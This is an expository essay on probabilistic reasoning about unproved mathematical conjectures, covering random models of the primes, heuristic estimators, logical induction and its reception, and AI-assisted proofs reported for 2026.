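Confirming a surprising consequence of a conjecture is much better evidence for it than confirming an expected one. Suppose a mathematician gives conjecture A a probability of 0.2 and knows that A implies B. If she gave B a probability of 0.8, confirming B raises her probability for A only to 0.25. If she gave B a probability of 0.25, confirming it raises her probability for A to 0.8.

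In another pattern, A is analogous to B, A turns out to be true, and B becomes more credible. Pólya's best-known example is Leonhard Euler's calculation of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on. A polynomial that equals 1 at zero is a product of factors (1 − x/r), one for each root r. The function sin(x)/x isn't a polynomial, but it equals 1 at zero and has roots at ±π, ±2π, ±3π and so on. Euler treated it as a polynomial anyway and wrote

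sin(x)/x = (1 − x²/π²)(1 − x²/4π²)(1 − x²/9π²)…

On the right, the coefficient of x² is −(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …)/π². In the usual series for sin(x)/x it is −1/6, so the sum must be π²/6, or about 1.644934. This agreed with the value Euler had found by adding up terms. A theorem of Karl Weierstrass justified the product in the nineteenth century.

In the comments on Yuan's *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016), the philosopher David Corfield discusses how proving one statement, A, can raise our confidence in another, B. He reports Pólya's explanation that we suspect some unknown common ground H that implies both. If H has a probability of 0.3, and A and B are independent with even chances when H is false, then B starts at 0.65 and rises to about 0.73 when someone proves A. The hard part is knowing when to suspect a common ground, an ability Pólya attributed to a mathematician's particular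 experience.

Corfield also gives a mathematical version of Garber's old-evidence case. A student has worked out a formula for the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off, and is 50% sure of it. A friend tells her that when the height is zero, her formula gives the correct area of a flat ring. She already knew the area of a ring, but not that her formula gives it. If she had assigned a probability of 0.1 to the formula being wrong and still passing this test, her credence rises to 0.5/0.6, or about 83%.

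### Treating the primes as random

Checking instances of a statement doesn't by itself give a probability for it. Kurt Gödel gave the example of the claim that for each n, at least one digit of pi between the nth and the n²th is not zero, and wrote that its probability tends to 1 as one verifies it for greater and greater n. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) quotes the logician George Boolos, who questioned whether it makes sense to ask at what n the probability passes 0.999. It does if we treat the digits as independent and random. The five digits strictly between the third and the ninth then have a 1 in 100,000 chance of all being zero, and the chances for larger n are far smaller, so the probability passes 0.999 once someone has checked n = 2.

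Harald Cramér proposed a random model of the primes in 1936. About one in ln x of the numbers near x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm, so Cramér considered a random set that includes each number x independently with probability 1/ln x. If a statement holds for almost every such set, it is probably true of the primes.

The Fermat numbers, F_n = 2^(2^n) + 1, are a simple test. The first five, F_0 to F_4, are 3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537. They are all prime, and Pierre de Fermat believed that the rest are too. The logarithm of F_n is about 2^n × ln 2, so in Cramér's model F_n is prime with probability 1/(2^n ln 2). The expected number of primes from F_5 onwards is

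(1/32 + 1/64 + 1/128 + …) / ln 2 = (1/16) / 0.693 ≈ 0.09.

The model therefore gives odds of about ten to one against any further Fermat primes. Euler found in 1732 that 641 divides F_5, and mathematicians have since shown that F_6 through F_32 are also composite.

But the model leaves out the fact that, from F_2 onwards, every prime factor of F_n is one more than a multiple of 2^(n+2). F_n therefore has no small factors and is more likely to be prime than other numbers of its size. Allowing for the missing factors below 2^(n+2) raises the expected number of primes from 0.09 to about 0.9. The practical conclusion still holds, because the terms from F_33 onwards add up to less than one ten-millionth even with the correction. Yuan mentions a fuller version of this argument by Kent Boklan and John Conway. The correction would have mattered a great deal before anyone had factored F_5.

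In 1923, G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood worked out such corrections for twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. In Cramér's model, x and x + 2 are both prime with probability about 1/(ln x)². But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Because x is not a multiple of 3, x + 2 is a multiple of 3 half the time instead of a third of the time, which multiplies the chance by 3/4. The prime 5 contributes a factor of 15/16, the prime 7 a factor of 35/36, and so on. Together, the corrections multiply the estimate by about 1.32. There are 440,312 twin prime pairs below 100 million, compared with about 334,000 predicted by the simple model and 440,368 by the corrected one.

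In the 1980s, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra devised a random model for class numbers. Each number field (a system of numbers that extends the fractions) has a class number, which is 1 exactly when whole numbers in that system factor into primes in only one way. In the model, the class number is the size of a random group, and a group's probability is inversely proportional to its number of symmetries. For the fields that come from adding the square root of a negative number to the fractions, Cohen and Lenstra predicted that about 44% of class numbers are divisible by 3, more than the one third one might guess. Tables of class numbers show a proportion close to their prediction.

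### Where the simple model fails

In Cramér's model, primes are spread evenly over fairly short stretches. If ln x is 1,000, the model predicts about a million primes among the billion numbers after x, give or take a thousand or so. More generally, for any fixed power λ above 2, it predicts about (ln x)^(λ−1) primes among the (ln x)^λ numbers after x, with a percentage error that shrinks to zero as x grows.

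Helmut Maier proved in 1985 that, for each λ, the true count of primes exceeds the prediction by at least some fixed percentage for infinitely many x, and falls short by at least that percentage for infinitely many others. The model gives this a probability of zero.

Maier's proof uses small factors again. Let Q be the product of all the primes up to some limit, and consider stretches of equal length that start at different multiples of Q. If 15 is divisible by one of those primes, so is every number that is 15 more than a multiple of Q, so position 15 can't hold a prime in any stretch. The same applies to every other position divisible by one of those primes. The primes are spread almost equally among the remaining positions, but the number of these positions is noticeably above average for some lengths and noticeably below it for others.

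In the 1990s Andrew Granville corrected Cramér's model by first removing every number with a small prime factor, then choosing among the rest at random with a correspondingly higher probability. This also changes the predicted size of the largest gaps between primes. Cramér's model suggests that the largest gaps near x are about (ln x)² long, while Granville's suggests that some are at least 12% longer.

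The count of twin primes is good evidence that number theorists don't just add corrections until the model fits, since Hardy and Littlewood's factor comes from divisibility and not from the data. But knowing which corrections to make takes judgement, and nobody has reduced that judgement to rules.

### Estimates that presume independence

In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) try to state the rules for heuristic arguments about unproved statements. They think most of these arguments are ordinary deductions plus one assumption, which is that if we know nothing about how X and Y are related, we estimate the average of their product as the product of their averages. Terence Tao had described this "basic heuristic" in 2012. Christiano, Neyman and Xu took a random sample from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that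 they could find a convincing argument of this kind for over 75% of the conjectures.

The assumption also applies outside number theory. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles data into a string of 256 bits. If each of the 2^256 possible 256-bit inputs has an independent 1 in 2^256 chance of producing all zeros, the probability that at least one does is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. This is a credence in a single mathematical statement, that such an input exists, and it is based on the function's structure rather than on a record of similar cases.

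"Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" proposes a "heuristic estimator" as the formal counterpart to a program that checks proofs. It is an efficient program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments and returns a best guess of the quantity's value. Suppose one argument shows that a circuit outputs 1 only if ten apparently unrelated bits are all 1, and that each bit is 1 half the time. The estimated probability that the circuit outputs 1 should be 1/1,024. If a second argument shows that two of the bits are almost always equal, the estimate should rise to about 1/512.

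In "Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu ask that the estimate of a sum equal the sum of the estimates, and that estimates take account of proofs and ignore irrelevant or repeated arguments. When no argument connects two quantities, the estimate of their product should be the product of their estimates. Simple candidates fail to meet these conditions. One takes the midpoint between the highest proved lower bound and the lowest proved upper bound. If A and B are each 0 or 1 and nothing more is provable, it gives each of the four possible combinations a probability of 1/2, so the probabilities total 2 instead of 1. They also propose a more elaborate estimator that tracks chosen correlations, but it can return probabilities below 0 or above 1. In 2022 they knew of no estimator that met all their conditions.

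They don't require every argument to improve the estimate. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and nothing else is known about them, so the estimate of A + B + C is 0. If A is in fact +1 and B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1. A valid proof that A is +1 then makes the estimate worse by moving it from 0 to +1, further from the true sum.

Heuristic probabilities don't always make sensible betting odds. The heuristic argument for twin primes gives probability 1 to there being infinitely many pairs. Unless it accounts for parity, the same argument also gives probability 1 to there being infinitely many primes x for which x + 1 is prime, which is impossible because one of the two must be even. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the number covers only the chance of a coincidence, not the chance that the argument has missed something. In a bet on a conjecture, the second risk is usually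 larger.

Research on estimators has since focused on what requirements they should meet. In a chapter of his thesis *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Eric Neyman studies circuits and asks for estimates that add up correctly and respect proofs. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explores the further requirement that an estimator be unable to predict its own errors. For example, if the estimate is 100 and the same arguments imply that it is probably 5 too low, it should have been 105.

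### What makes a bet on a theorem fair

MacFie starts from the bets instead of the arguments and considers only statements that an algorithm can settle, because a bet on any other statement might never pay out.

MacFie evaluates methods that must answer a family of questions within a time limit, because a trivial program can print the right answer to any single question. One way to score these methods is by the squared distance from the truth, averaged over the questions. Suppose the questions are whether late digits of pi are 7s, and a tenth of them are. A method that always answers 1/10 will average about 0.09, and one that always answers 0.99 will average about 0.88. Averaging matters because if we judged methods by their worst case, the best answer to any family we couldn't solve exactly would always be 1/2.

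This justifies 1/10 without relying on the agent's opinions, but the justification depends on the choice of family. The same statement belongs to many families, as Gaifman's 100-digit numbers did, and a method with one famous answer built in will appear accurate on that question. MacFie concludes that some subjectivity is likely to remain.

In 1993, the mathematician Doron Zeilberger predicted that mathematicians would come to accept "semi-rigorous" proofs. He imagined an abstract from around 2100 announcing that Goldbach's conjecture is true with probability above 0.99999, and that certainty would cost $10 billion. If the probability depends on a choice of family, it is unclear what such a paper would have established. Errors would also build up: if an argument relies on 100,000 independent results, each with a 0.99999 probability of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only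 about 37%.

MacFie also describes a market in which a seller prices the answers to hard questions and a buyer looks for mistakes. Suppose each question is whether a formula built from "and", "or" and "not" can be true. A 2007 result by Dan Gutfreund, Ronen Shaltiel and Amnon Ta-Shma implies that if P ≠ NP, then for every polynomial-time seller, some polynomial-time buyer will gain more than a fixed amount on formulas of infinitely many lengths. Logical induction avoids this problem by giving the market more computing time than its traders.

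### Conjectures that AI settled in 2026

The Riemann hypothesis was a stock example of a statement that is unproved but probably true, and Yuan used it that way in 2016. The hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on one line, and it implies that the primes are distributed about as regularly as a random set. Bernhard Riemann called it "very probable" in 1859, in a passage quoted at the start of Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By 2025 the evidence included trillions of zeros that computers had checked, the random model, and André Weil's proof of an analogous statement in the 1940s.

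On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent programs had checked the proof. The proof derives from Sergei Stepanov's argument for the analogous statement, so the analogy that had made the hypothesis credible also helped to prove it. Mathematicians had certainty before they had a readable explanation, whereas Zeilberger had expected certainty to become a luxury.

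The proof shows that confident people were right, but not how much confidence the earlier evidence justified. Some experts were confident but wrong about how fast matrices can be multiplied. The best possible method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n^ω steps, and computer scientists had long wondered what ω is. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that ω is 2, although Aaronson saw no strong argument for that. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that ω is 9/4.

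Forecasts of when a proof will come have done no better. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) lists past predictions about the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. The 2006 prediction of a proof by 2011 was wrong, and the 2016 prediction of a proof by 2026 was right. The January 2026 prediction was that a proof would take another 10 to 20 years, but OpenAI published one that October.

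P versus NP was still open, and two leading complexity theorists who both believe that P ≠ NP disagreed about the prospects of a proof. On 25 November, Aaronson wrote of feeling for the first time that "a proof of P ≠ NP is not far", partly because the result on matrices includes a proof that no faster method exists. Aaronson had never expected proving that to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. Eight days later, Lance Fortnow predicted in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that no proof would come in Fortnow's lifetime, "by man or machine". A proof has to show that every efficient algorithm fails, and Fortnow sees no good way to do that.

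They had largely the same public evidence. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow had just explained Anthropic's proof of the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP and called it the field's most important result of the year so far. The disagreement is about how much success on neighbouring problems tells us about this one. Under Pólya's pattern, such success should count for something, but the pattern doesn't specify how much. MacFie notes that Pólya expected equally expert mathematicians to differ in such cases.

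### Learning a frequency and having a reason

Logical induction explains part of this practice. If 44% of the class numbers that Cohen and Lenstra studied are divisible by 3, and no efficient method can predict which, the probabilities that a logical inductor assigns to such claims will approach 44%. But the traders in its market need only count the cases already settled, and nothing in the market corresponds to the symmetries of groups that led Cohen and Lenstra to expect 44%.

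Christiano and colleagues make a similar point about the twin prime conjecture. A logical inductor would not automatically raise its probability for the conjecture when given the heuristic argument, though it could eventually learn to rely on such arguments after many of them had predicted well. A heuristic estimator is supposed to recognise a good argument the first time it is given one.

The criterion places only weak limits on prices that shrink quickly, as the Fermat numbers show. If all of them from F_5 onwards are composite, the price of "F_n is prime" on day n must tend to zero. But if each price is ten times what Cramér's model suggests, a trader who sells one share in each, starting with F_5, collects only about 90 cents in total. That profit is bounded, so it isn't exploitation. The criterion therefore gives no reason to prefer an expected number of primes from F_5 onwards of 0.09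 to one of 0.9, whereas the argument about small factors does.

Corfield complained in 2016 that logical induction did little to explain what gives a mathematician a reasoned degree of belief in a particular conjecture. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of its inventors, replied in the same discussion on Yuan's page that it does detect analogies. If a program can quickly write out two sequences of statements that are usually true or false together, the prices will come to reflect this. If some efficient procedure reproduces mathematicians' creative leaps, a trader can use it, and the prices must become at least as accurate as the procedure's predictions.

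Mike Shulman, another mathematician in the discussion, doubted that many real analogies take the form of two matched lists. Euler compared one function with polynomials and had no long series of similar comparisons to learn from. Benson-Tilsen's second point doesn't need matched lists, but it also concerns accuracy over an endless series of predictions. A logical inductor could therefore have given the Riemann hypothesis a 5% probability the day before Alpöge released the proof.

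## Who has cited, extended, criticised or passed over logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues posted their full paper, which runs to more than a hundred pages, online in September 2016 and last revised it in 2020. In 2017 they presented a shorter account at Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge, a conference where computer scientists, economists and philosophers have discussed problems like logical omniscience since the 1980s. Mathematicians took up the full paper within days, and computer science researchers have since drawn on it and criticised it. Philosophers who write about logical omniscience have paid it much less attention.

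### The discussion in 2016

Yuan introduced the paper on 19 September 2016 on the n-Category Café, a group blog about mathematics, physics and philosophy, hoping that it would get more attention from mathematicians. The comments continued for nine days. Terence Tao and John Baez took part, but the most persistent critic was the philosopher David Corfield, who had defended Bayesian reasoning about mathematics in a 2003 book and met a good deal of scepticism at the time.

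Corfield's best example is the Poincaré conjecture, which says roughly that a finite three-dimensional space without edges must be a sphere if every loop in it can shrink to a point. According to the mathematician John Morgan, experts had no settled opinion on it until William Thurston proposed the geometrization conjecture, a much broader claim that implies it. Thurston's evidence for the broader claim had no direct bearing on the Poincaré conjecture, yet experts came to believe both. Morgan called this paradoxical. (Grigori Perelman proved both conjectures in the early 2000s.)

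Corfield sees no paradox. Suppose an expert gives the broad conjecture a probability of 0.25, and gives the Poincaré conjecture a one-in-three chance if the broad one is false. Her probability for the Poincaré conjecture is then 0.25 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.5. If Thurston's evidence raises her probability for the broad conjecture to 0.85 and leaves the one-in-three chance unchanged, her probability for the Poincaré conjecture rises to 0.85 + 0.15 × 1/3 = 0.9.

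In the limit, a logical inductor would give the Poincaré conjecture at least as high a probability as the geometrization conjecture, which implies it. But that doesn't explain why Thurston's results on one class of spaces should have made anyone confident of a claim about all of them, and Corfield wanted a theory to explain judgements of that kind. "Logical Induction" admits that its algorithm can't direct its effort at a chosen question, and Corfield based his complaint on this admission.

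The mathematician Mike Shulman didn't see how the two were related, because being unable to look for evidence is different from being unable to weigh it. He added that if every such algorithm had this limitation, there might be no way to tell in advance which mathematical statements are relevant to one another, which would be an interesting discovery. Yuan answered that how mathematicians actually use analogies is probably a question for cognitive science, whereas Garrabrant and colleagues were asking how an ideal reasoner with limited computing power should think.

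Yuan's distinction is sound, but it doesn't answer the complaint. Whether Thurston's evidence justified a probability of 0.9 or only 0.6 is a question about how experts ought to have reasoned, and the logical induction criterion allows either figure.

Tao mentioned a different approach proposed by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, a "Bayesian" counterpart to standard complexity theory in which probabilities express what a limited reasoner should believe about a fixed mathematical object. Tao noted that it did not yet have much of a rigorous framework. Baez recommended economists' work on bounded rationality, which takes into account the effort of thinking.

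Nate Soares, one of the inventors of logical induction, hoped that it would lead to a good theory of bounded rationality and listed some remaining problems. Nobody knew which results of game theory hold for players with limited reasoning, or how a reasoner should choose which computations to run. Soares also wanted a way to evaluate choices that a program will not make. Suppose two copies of a program play the prisoner's dilemma and both defect. We would like to say that both would have done better if the program had cooperated. But the program's code determines that it defects, so a world in which it cooperates is logically impossible.

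The most specific criticisms of logical induction have come from two groups that later developed their own theories. Oesterheld and colleagues objected to using its prices to choose actions, and Christiano and colleagues objected that it is slow to give weight to a good heuristic argument.

In 2017 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy reported that a machine-learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very positively. It counted the review in favour of a larger grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which produced the work, though its technical advisers' opinions still left it sceptical, on balance, about the institute's research. The report is evidence that the work impressed a qualified outsider, but Open Philanthropy did not name the reviewer, and the report contains no argument for readers to examine.

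### Five papers that do not cite it

The table shows whether five papers on logical omniscience, all later than logical induction, list it in their references. For comparison, it includes three older works that propose ways to weaken omniscience. It uses the journal version of Dogramaci's paper and the authors' drafts of the others.

| Paper | Hacking, 1967 | Garber, 1983 | Gaifman, 2004 | Logical induction |
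|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogramaci, 2018 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Skipper and Bjerring, 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pettigrew, 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Elga and Rayo, 2021 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mercier and colleagues, 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The neglect is one-sided, since Garrabrant and colleagues credit Good, Savage, Hacking, Gaifman and Eells with many of the requirements they try to meet.

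These five verdicts are not independent, however, because each paper cites work by someone who wrote one of the others. Dogramaci cites unpublished manuscripts by Elga and Rayo, as do Skipper and Bjerring. Pettigrew cites Dogramaci as well as Skipper and Bjerring, and Mercier and colleagues cite Pettigrew. Elga and Rayo cite the three earlier papers and thank Dogramaci and Skipper for their help. Their list of ten works on the probabilistic form of the problem includes all three papers but not logical induction. Researchers who find the literature through one another's references will tend to miss the same works.

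None of the five explains the omission, so we can only infer the reason. Elga and Rayo's manuscripts show that they cite unpublished work when they know about it, which counts against the possibility that philosophers overlook work that hasn't appeared in their journals. Elga and Rayo also cite a 2012 paper by Nicholas Hay, Stuart Russell and colleagues on how to select computations, which Soares had recommended in the 2016 discussion, so the two groups were reading some of the same computer science.

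Vocabulary may have played a part. The inventors of logical induction usually call their subject "logical uncertainty", which a search for "logical omniscience" would not find. However, the title of their shorter account includes "logical non-omniscience".

A difference in aims seems to me a better explanation of why four of the papers leave out logical induction. All four describe or judge the reasoning of ordinary people, whereas no credences a person holds over a lifetime can violate the logical induction criterion. Skipper and Bjerring complain that existing theories either replace omniscience with another unattainable ideal or require no logical competence at all. They could make both complaints about logical induction, which requires coherence in the limit and nothing on any particular day. A philosopher who knew the work well could reasonably leave it out of a paper about how people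 reason.

This explanation doesn't fit Mercier and colleagues, who want a computable probability that learns logic. They reject probabilities that don't reflect how sentences are related, because using a logical language would then be pointless, and say they need "a middle ground". The daily prices of a logical inductor are an obvious candidate. Mercier and colleagues would also like to move from arithmetic to second-order arithmetic, which can express much more of the mathematics that scientists use, but they expect this to make an interesting computable probability even harder to find. Logical induction already covers any theory whose axioms a computer can list, including second-order arithmetic with its usual axioms. They might still reject logical induction because nobody knows how fast its prices converge, but that would be a reason to discuss it.

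Citation counts can't show whether these authors had never heard of logical induction or had read it and found it irrelevant. Five papers on closely related questions also can't show how common the omission is in philosophy as a whole. A citation would not have shown much by itself either. Counts of journal references also miss engagement elsewhere, such as Corfield's series of blog comments on the theory.

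### Changing one's mind without new evidence

Logical induction fits well with the philosophical tradition of Richard Jeffrey. Pettigrew lists Jeffrey among the philosophers who wanted to weaken Bayesian theory enough to allow for ignorance of logic, and some supporters of logical induction see it as a development of his later position, radical probabilism.

In the standard Bayesian account, a person learns by becoming certain of some sentence and then conditioning on it. Jeffrey objected that experience often doesn't supply such a sentence. Imagine someone who looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight. Her credence that it is green rises from 0.3 to 0.7, but she can't state anything she has become certain of that would account for the change. Jeffrey proposed that she should revise her other credences by the rule

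P_new(A) = P_old(A given green) × P_new(green) + P_old(A given not green) × P_new(not green).

If she thinks the cloth has a 90% chance of matching her curtains if it is green and a 10% chance if it isn't, her credence in a match rises from 0.34 to 0.66.

Radical probabilism doesn't require every change of credence to begin with a particular group of sentences, such as "the cloth is green" and "the cloth is not green". The remaining constraints concern how credences develop over time. For example, if someone trusts the way she will form her later credences, her present credence in a sentence should equal the credence she expects to have in it later.

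A strict Bayesian can reply that the woman did become certain that she had a particular visual experience. This reply may work for the cloth, but it doesn't help with mathematics. Someone who spends an hour thinking about a conjecture and becomes more confident may have made no observation that would explain the change. If they finished a calculation, the Bayesian would have to say that they were certain of its result before they started.

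In logical induction, the price of a conjecture can change on a day when the deductive process proves nothing relevant to it, because a new trader may join the market and bid up the price. Even so, the prices converge, become calibrated in the weaker sense and come to satisfy conditions of trust in their own later values.

Dutch book arguments for radical probabilism usually assume the bookie knows the agent's present credences but not her future ones. This restriction makes little sense when the agent is a known program, because a bookie with enough time could run the program to learn her future credences. Garrabrant and colleagues limit the bookie's computing time, so a trader may have the agent's program but can't always run it fast enough to profit.

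Jeffrey's position raises the question of which changes of mind deserve trust. Someone who learns that a drug will make her sure of A tomorrow shouldn't become surer of it today. The theorems about self-trust in logical induction concern the probabilities that a particular algorithm would produce, so they don't justify an inductor's trust in what its computer prints after a fault. They also don't guarantee that different inductors will agree. Two inductors for Peano arithmetic can forever assign different probabilities to a sentence that the theory neither proves nor refutes.

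### Traders as scientific theories

Other supporters see logical induction as a model of how science works. A hypothesis in Solomonoff's theory of prediction assigns a probability to every possible string of observations, but scientific theories are rarely so complete. The law of conservation of momentum, for instance, doesn't imply a boiling point for alcohol. A trader can bet on the few questions its strategy covers and ignore the rest. Traders also enter the market over time, just as new theories enter science, and several can be right at once about different subjects.

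This reading's comparison between a trader's wealth and the amount of truth in its theory is much weaker. If a successful trader divided its money among a hundred nearly identical copies, each copy would be poorer but no less accurate. A trader can also grow rich by exploiting the difference when "A or B" costs less than A, without estimating whether A or B is true. In the published algorithm, wealth also depends on the order chosen for listing the traders, which has nothing to do with truth.

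Scientists also give a corrected theory most of the credit of the old one, as when astronomers adjust a theory that has made a thousand good predictions. In logical induction, by contrast, a new trader that improves on an old one has to build up its own winnings. Supporters have suggested letting traders invest in one another, but this would make the market much more complicated.

Work on theories that cover only part of the evidence has led to more exact results. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, considers a sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit repeats the one before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no rule that a program could find. A sensible forecaster should learn to predict the even bits. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane showed that Solomonoff's forecaster can fail to do so. They chose the odd bits based on the forecaster's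 own predictions, so that it repeatedly gave the correct value of an even bit a probability well below 1. A version whose probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1 does learn the rule.

A market could avoid this failure if its traders could see each bit as it arrived. A trader that used only the rule about even bits could then keep betting on them until their prices were right, without having to predict the odd bits.

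In 2017 Vanessa Kosoy studied forecasting with such incomplete models, representing each partial rule by the set of all probability distributions that obey it. This set is convex, meaning that a weighted average of any two distributions in it is also in it. According to Kusum, Kosoy's main theorem gives a forecaster for any list of incomplete models that meets certain conditions. If the true distribution obeys one of the models, the forecasts converge to that model with probability 1.

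### A predictor with a bound on its errors

Kusum obtains a similar result, for a narrower class of models, by changing Solomonoff's theory. No algorithm can compute the ordinary Solomonoff forecaster, so the forecaster may be unable to match a rival hypothesis defined in terms of its predictions. Kusum gives the theory's programs access to a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about the output probabilities of other programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. When a definite answer would produce a contradiction, the oracle may answer at random. Programs with access to the oracle can use the forecaster's own predictions to define rivals, and the forecaster still matches these rivals up to a constant factor.

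The models in Kusum's theorem set a lower and an upper limit on the probability that the next bit is 1, given the bits so far. For the rule about even bits, both limits equal the preceding bit whenever an even bit is due, and otherwise they are 0 and 1, so no prediction of an odd bit can count as an error. Let d_t be the distance between the forecast for bit t and the permitted range. If the true distribution respects the limits, then

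2 × E(d_1² + d_2² + d_3² + …) ≤ (K + C) × ln 2,

where E is the expected value, K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the limits, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the model. If K + C were 100, the forecaster could expect to miss the permitted range by more than 0.1 fewer than 3,500 times in its entire existence. The logical induction criterion sets no comparable limit on total error.

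Kusum also compares the forecaster with logical inductors on bias, the average difference between predictions and outcomes. A logical inductor's bias is sure to converge to zero only if the answers arrive soon enough. Kusum proves that the forecaster's bias converges to zero for every sequence of bits, because the forecaster always sees one bit before predicting the next. The result also holds for a selected group of predictions, such as those near 70%, as long as the weights in the average depend computably on the forecasts and add up to infinity.

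The proof sets a rival against the forecaster, much as Garrabrant and colleagues use traders. Suppose the forecaster gives certain bits a 70% chance of being 1, and 80% of them are. A rival that copies all its other predictions but says 80% for these gains on it steadily. Over ten such bits with eight 1s, the probability the rival gave to what happened, relative to the forecaster's, grows by a factor of

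(0.8/0.7)^8 × (0.2/0.3)^2 ≈ 1.29.

After 1,000 bits the rival is ahead by a factor of more than 100 billion, and its lead keeps growing. But with the oracle, this rival is one of the hypotheses that the forecaster matches up to a constant factor, so its lead can't grow without limit and the forecaster must correct the bias.

The stronger guarantees require a reflective oracle, which no computer can implement exactly, though an algorithm can approach one in the limit. The forecaster is also no use as a model of uncertainty about mathematics. A short program prints the digits of pi, so the forecaster would soon predict them almost perfectly instead of giving each possible digit a probability of 1/10. Kusum's theorems can therefore be compared with logical induction, but they don't replace it as an account of how a limited reasoner should regard a digit it can't compute.

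### Predicting another program

In the September 2026 survey for mathematicians, Levine suggests a use for logical induction when computer programs must decide whether to cooperate. Two programs play the prisoner's dilemma once, and each can read the other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates if it can prove in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each must first prove that the other will cooperate.

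The argument relies on a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955. If Peano arithmetic proves "if A is provable, then A is true", then it also proves A. Let A be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate". If A has a proof, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, and will cooperate in turn, which makes A true. This reasoning can be formalized in Peano arithmetic, so Peano arithmetic proves "if A is provable, then A is true". By Löb's theorem it therefore proves A, and both programs cooperate.

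A practical FairBot has to limit its search for proofs. The mathematician Andrew Critch, another of the inventors of logical induction, studied a version that considers only proofs of up to k symbols, and argued that two copies cooperate if k is large enough. Levine asks for an explicit value of k and notes that part of Critch's argument needs repair. If the search reaches its limit without finding a proof, the program has no answer to act on, though there may be good reason to expect that its opponent will probably cooperate. Levine proposes that the program could then use a logical inductor's price for "the opponent cooperates" as an estimate of how likely cooperation is.

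The proposal is one paragraph long, and Levine doesn't say how a program should act on the price. An opponent that could calculate the price might exploit a program that cooperated whenever the price was above 90 cents. FairBot, by contrast, never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided that Peano arithmetic proves only truths about what programs do. Also, the logical induction criterion would constrain the prices only if the program faced an endless series of opponents.
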